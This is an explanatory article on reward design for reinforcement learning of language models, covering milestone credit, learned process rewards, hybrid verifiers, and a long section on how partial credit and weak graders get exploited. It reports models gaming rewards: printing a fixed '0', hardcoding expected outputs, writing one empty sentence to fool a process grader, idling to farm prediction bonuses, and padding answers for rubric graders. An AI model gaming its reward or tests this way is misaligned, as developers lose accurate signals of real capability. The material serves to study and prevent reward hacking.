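An agent may need dozens of actions to complete a task, and some environments report useful events along the way. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, an agent that has to heat an apple and put it on a table must first pick it up. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, give credit for such events with a method called BEACON. An action at step t that leads to a milestone at step t_k earns

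r_t = R × γ^(t_k − t)

where R is the value of the milestone and γ is 0.95. If R is 1 and the agent picks up the apple at step 4, its first four actions earn 0.86, 0.90, 0.95 and 1. Actions after the last milestone it reaches earn nothing.

BEACON compares each action's reward with the average reward per action among attempts that reached the same milestone. Suppose a second attempt takes eight steps to pick up the apple. The average is 0.88, so the final action before the milestone gets an advantage of +0.12 in both attempts. The first action gets −0.03 in the faster attempt and −0.19 in the slower one. Training adds this advantage to the usual GRPO advantage for the final result.

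With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON succeeded in 92.9% of the longest ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. The table shows success rates across all ALFWorld tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final result only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half of the milestones removed | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Random points in place of milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
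| Credit only for the action that reaches a milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Equal credit for every action before a milestone | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Milestones only, no credit for the final result | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Random points gave almost no benefit, so most of the gain came from rewarding real progress. Milestones were a poor substitute for the final result in ALFWorld, where an agent can reach several of them without completing the task.

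The researchers also report that the share of attempts providing a useful signal rose from 23.7% to 82.0%. The lower figure seems to count only full successes under GRPO, although failures also affect training when other attempts in the group succeed. The share of attempts with an advantage close to zero is a fairer measure, and late in training it was about 55% for GRPO and 10% for BEACON.

If the environment reports no milestones, a learned model can estimate progress. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained one to predict the chance of success after each action. It learns from errors in both the prediction and its change since the previous action:

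½(M_t − Q_t)² + [(M_t − M_(t−1)) − (Q_t − Q_(t−1))]²

M_t is the prediction after action t, and Q_t is the target value. Suppose opening a login page raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5. One model predicts a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and another predicts a fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Both are off by 0.1 before and after the action. The second term is 0 for the first model and 0.04 for the second, which wrongly predicts that the action lowers the chance of success.

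The targets come from complete attempts and the model's own predictions. An alternative, sampling continuations from each action, used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a simple grid world, and gave slightly worse results.

Most of the evidence comes from search, where the reward model chooses among the agent's possible actions. On 100 WebShop tasks, the agent succeeded in 76% with AgentPRM and 57% with a model trained to judge only complete attempts. In a short reinforcement learning test on two other tasks, AgentPRM also gave better and steadier results than other learned reward models. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) also uses the name AgentPRM, but for an earlier method that does sample complete attempts to estimate the value of each action.

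### Combining a verifier with a learned score

A rule-based verifier for mathematics can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, while a learned reward model can give a wrong answer a high score. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues tested both in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but missed about a third of the correct ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model accepted 92% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones.

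Their method, HERO, lets the verifier divide the answers into correct and incorrect groups, then uses the reward model to rank the answers within each group. If u is an answer's learned score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest in its group to 1 for the highest, the reward is

- −α + 2αu for an answer that the verifier rejects
- 1 − β + 2βu for an answer that it accepts.

Suppose α and β are both 0.05. Three rejected answers with learned scores of 1, 3 and 5 get rewards of −0.05, 0 and +0.05. Two accepted answers with learned scores of 2 and 6 get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05. The accepted answer that scored 2 still gets far more reward than the rejected answer that scored 5.

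This protection disappears when the verifier rejects every answer in a group, because the learned score then determines the whole update. If the group contained only the three rejected answers, dividing by the standard deviation would give them GRPO advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, however small α is.

HERO also multiplies each problem's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the learned scores vary more. Standard GRPO would cancel this weight in the same division, so it can have an effect only if training skips the division or applies the weight afterwards.

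The table shows average test accuracy for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Verifier | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
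| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Verifier | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| Mixed | Verifier | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO had the highest average in every setting. Its lead was largest after training on problems the verifier could check well, and much smaller after training on hard-to-check ones. Grading only the rejected answers raised accuracy on the easy-to-check tests to 61.4%, nearly as high as the full method. Using a reward model with ten times as many parameters did not clearly improve results.

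A mixture can also use different rewards for different questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used verifiers for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either alone.

### What a constructed score needs

A constructed score is worth using only if it agrees with the final goal, differs between the model's current attempts and takes little work compared with producing those attempts. Meeting one requirement well doesn't make up for a serious weakness in another. An exact match with the developers' patch almost guarantees a correct repair, but it hardly ever occurs. Random milestones in ALFWorld take no work and give partial credit to failed attempts, but they are unrelated to the task.

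Developers can check all three properties before training by generating several attempts at each of a few hundred tasks. They can count the tasks whose attempts receive different scores, and compare the grader's computing time with the time taken to generate the attempts. To measure agreement, they can compare the grader's ranking of the attempts at each task with a ranking from experts or a slower, more reliable test.

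That ranking has to be within each task, because GRPO compares only attempts at the same task. Suppose a grader gives every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard question 0.2. Its scores would correlate well with correctness across the whole set, but they would produce no update. The checks also need to be repeated as the model improves.

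## When does partial credit teach the wrong behaviour?

Partial credit teaches the wrong behaviour when a model has an easier way to earn it than getting closer to a full solution. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, ran into this problem while training Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a programming language rare in training data. Their standard reward was binary. In two further runs, a program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output earned 0.2.

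In those runs, the models often labelled their answer a "draft" and wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem. The table shows how often each model's programs passed every test.

| Reward | 105 unseen contest problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With partial credit, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With partial credit, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

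The drop on the contest problems is large, but the drop on LiveCodeBench is less certain, because 16 runs with the binary reward, some with different settings, scored from 19.4% to 23.0% on that benchmark. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, and models learned to copy the expected answers into their programs.

### When a safe answer beats an honest attempt

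Suppose an honest attempt at a problem passes every test with probability p and crashes with probability c. Otherwise it runs but prints the wrong output. Its expected reward is

p + 0.2(1 − p − c)

Suppose a correct program earns 1, a program that runs but gives the wrong answer earns 0.2, and a program that crashes earns 0. A program that only prints "0" never crashes, so it reliably earns 0.2. A real attempt that is correct with probability p and crashes with probability c has a higher expected reward only if 0.8p is greater than 0.2c, which means that p must exceed c/4.

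If honest attempts crash 40% of the time and succeed 2% of the time, they earn 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.136 on average, less than the safe program's 0.2. At that crash rate, the model would have to solve the problem more than 10% of the time for honest attempts to earn more than the safe program. Without the risk of a crash, an honest attempt would never earn less than the safe program. But crashes are common in a language that a model has barely learned. In OCaml, another language in the study, about 55% of the programs sampled from the untrained model had syntax errors.

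For a partial reward of r, the condition becomes

p > rc / (1 − r)

| Partial reward | Success rate needed | If 40% of honest attempts crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | c | 40% |
| 0.2 | c/4 | 10% |
| 0.1 | c/9 | 4.4% |
| 0.05 | c/19 | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | c/99 | 0.4% |

A smaller partial reward therefore makes honest attempts worthwhile on more problems, but GRPO cancels this benefit in groups without a full success. If five of eight programs print the wrong output and three crash, their advantages are +0.77 and −1.29 whether the partial reward is 0.2 or 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At a success rate of 2%, 52% of groups of 32, the size used in *Agnostics*, contain no success. In those groups, the model learns only to avoid crashing, and the surest way to do that is to print "0". A model that learns to do this on hard problems may also do it on problems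 it could have solved, which would explain the lower scores.

### Three faults in a partial score

An earlier case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) reports that it scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points were a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based, so they changed which behaviour scored best, as with the circling bicycle.

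The boat and the program that prints "0" both earn credit without making progress. A partial score can also rank failures in the wrong order, or guide the agent only part of the way to the exact goal, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model can earn credit without progress | Printing "0" for a reward of 0.2 | Remove the credit, or pay it only after success |
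| The score ranks failures wrongly | A slow program passes more tests than one that needs a small fix | Measure something else; smaller credit leaves the order unchanged |
| The score stops short of the goal | Answering 118 instead of 117 earns most of the credit | Pay much more for the last step, or switch to an exact check |

### Agents that learned to be predictable

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a dense reward that looked harmless. Language-model agents carried out household chores in ALFWorld. At each step, the agent also predicted a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a simple rule checked the prediction. Completing the task earned 10, and each step earned

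0.1 × (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

where Φ_t is the accuracy of the prediction at step t. These bonuses telescope, so they add up to at most 0.1 per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

Training with GRPO still made the agents stop completing tasks. The success rate of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose to 34% by update 25, began to fall around update 45 and reached zero at update 85. By then the model predicted its observations perfectly and used all 50 steps of every attempt. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters ended up the same way. The "dark room" is a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprises doesn't just stay in a dark room.

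The guarantee for potential-based shaping didn't apply because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions, which the agent could improve by staying in familiar places. The bonuses cancel out when a designer adds them up over an attempt, but they didn't here because this version of GRPO compared individual steps.

The small weight of 0.1 did not help either. When every attempt in a group fails, most of the variation in reward comes from the predictions, so GRPO's division cancels the weight, just as it cancels the size of the partial reward for printing "0". Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages of up to about 7 to 9, and all three runs ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. As the agent succeeded less often, more groups contained only failures, so predictions determined more of the updates, which reduced its success further.

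The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter model under different versions of the training. Each figure is an average over the last six checks during training.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| With the prediction reward, leaving out groups that all failed | 39.6% |
| With the prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
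| Without either the prediction reward or the division | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. On WebShop, the simulated shop, it lowered the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0%. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random bonuses that varied by the same amount, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4% rather than zero. Amplified noise was therefore harmful on its own, but the complete collapse seems to have required a bonus that the agent could learn to collect.

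Most of these results come from single runs, and all the models are from the Qwen3 family. Still, PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by a group's standard deviation, didn't collapse when used with the same prediction reward.

### Fooling a process reward model

A learned grader can give partial credit to text that only looks like progress. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available process reward models for mathematics, two from the Skywork series and one from Qwen.

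Researchers first edited existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution rightly left its score almost unchanged. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 with the Qwen grader but only by 0.15 with the larger Skywork grader. They then searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With the smallest grader (1.5 billion parameters), one string raised the average score on eight unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. It consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The search barely worked on the larger Skywork grader and failed on the Qwen grader.

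Ordinary reinforcement learning was still enough to exploit the Qwen grader. The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

| Grader | Reward by the end of training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 0% |

With the Qwen grader, the model learned to write only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This grader checks each step for mistakes and scores the solution by its worst step. Every step in a real solution is therefore another chance to lose reward, and the model avoided that risk by writing an opening sentence with no reasoning to mark wrong.

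The model trained with the Skywork grader wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. Its average score on unseen problems rose from 0.25 to 0.64 during training, but fell to 0.47 when the researchers rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. The rest remained after rephrasing but didn't lead to correct answers.

AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so its accuracy might have stayed low even with a better reward. But the experiment shows that high process scores don't require correct answers.

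*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that adding up step scores encourages a model to chase high-scoring steps, and that using the lowest future score instead greatly reduces reward hacking. Using the lowest score doesn't fully prevent it, though, because the model still doesn't have to make progress, as the one-sentence solution shows.

### Gaming the rubric and its grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric grader's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the grader's bias and random noise. A bias that raised every answer's score equally would cancel out in GRPO. Biases that favour some answers over others, such as a preference for longer answers, are dangerous because training can raise the bias part of the score instead of the quality.

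*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered medical and science questions. One grader supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked its judgments. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members.

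| Grader used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require a drug's name and dose, and the grader would accept the name alone. In most of the other cases, the grader gave credit for something the answer never said, or for a related but different point.

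A better grader solved only part of the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

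The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. A long answer could therefore earn most of the credit even if it added false claims. However, the judges were all language models, and each configuration was trained only once.

Other evidence suggests that a cheap grader is often good enough. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared 12 graders on medical, legal and financial tasks. Two low-cost ways of choosing a grader led to final scores only 1 to 3 points below the best grader's on average. But training with the weakest grader made a 1.7-billion-parameter model worse, and an 8-billion-parameter model that graded its own answers also got worse. Agreement with stronger judges helped identify very weak graders but didn't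 reliably pick out the best one.

### Binary rewards can be wrong too

A binary reward removes partial credit, but it can still teach the wrong behaviour if its check is inaccurate. A false positive is a wrong answer that the check accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how false positives affect training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each. Five runs rewarded programs that passed these tests. Five matching runs instead used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

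The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. An audit confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong, while the rest included cases where the tests were at fault. False positives inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Yet on unseen problems, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, which could be due to chance.

The share of false positives also didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to exploit the tests. The runs lasted only 400 updates, and a larger model or longer training could give a different result.

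*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a more harmful case. Models had to find a general logical rule behind a set of examples, but the verifier checked only whether their output gave the right results on those examples. Training with this verifier led models to stop looking for rules and use shortcuts instead. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong MBPP program passes the tests for only one problem, whereas a shortcut that works on every rule-finding problem earns reward throughout training. Printing "0" for partial credit is a similar shortcut.

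### Paying for success first

Reserving most of the reward for full success makes safe but useless answers less attractive, as the threshold calculation shows. In groups without a success, this works only if training also skips the division by the standard deviation. A partial reward of 0.01 then produces updates a twentieth as large as a reward of 0.2 would.

A stricter remedy is to give no credit for steps unless the result is correct. *ReCode* (2025) rewards a program's reasoning only if the program passes its tests. *H²R* (2026) does the same in mathematics. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

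0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

where p is a score for the solution's steps. With this rule, a seven-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 45.7%, compared with 41.3% for a softer version and 39.1% when wrong answers could earn the full step reward. Without the rule, 34.2% of wrong answers had step scores of at least 3. The accuracy figures match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the differences may amount to only two or three problems.

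This remedy also removes the main advantage of partial credit, because a group of attempts produces no update if they all fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a similar rule stopped an agent from gaming its rewards for good behaviour, but warns that the rule can leave a model with nothing to learn from on a very hard task. For such tasks, it recommends training on examples first, adding partial credit or starting with easier problems.

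Fading out partial credit keeps the early signal, but the timing matters. In DELTA, switching from the pass rate to a binary reward eventually led to nearly complete success on one family of puzzles. In Wang's study, fading out the prediction reward while the agent was still improving left it with a success rate of 40.1%, which was worse than never using the reward. When the reward faded more slowly, performance still collapsed, and it didn't recover during about 30 final updates with almost no prediction reward.

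### Changing the tests and watching the real goal

Changing the tests makes a trick that satisfies one of them less useful. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, checking each answer on logically equivalent versions of the problem eliminated the shortcuts. Developers can also look for and repair weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) deliberately generates wrong answers and compares a verifier's decisions with those of a stricter one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics.

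*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out some of a rubric's criteria at each update. It scores all answers in a group on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. Similar criteria can weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement goes unscored only one time in eight. A second version therefore leaves out similar criteria together.

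The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 updates, they had a stronger model grade the Qwen model's answers on other benchmarks. The table shows the scores the stronger model gave for the basic method.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, updates 400–600 | Science, best | Science, updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
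| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria reduced the later decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model than continuing to train with any of the three methods.

Developers can't identify that point from the training reward. In the ordinary medical run, the score on the test questions rose to 72% when graded by GPT-4o-mini, but when graded by the stronger model it peaked around update 240 and then fell. The stronger grader cost at least 20 times as much per token, but developers can afford to use one this way because it grades only occasional checkpoints.

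Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require another grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as training improved the model. When the model was trained with the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within about 100 updates of the peak in the panel's scores.

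When an exact check exists, developers can record full successes separately from partial credit. In the *Agnostics* runs, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions, a sign that the models were learning to collect the 0.2 partial credit.
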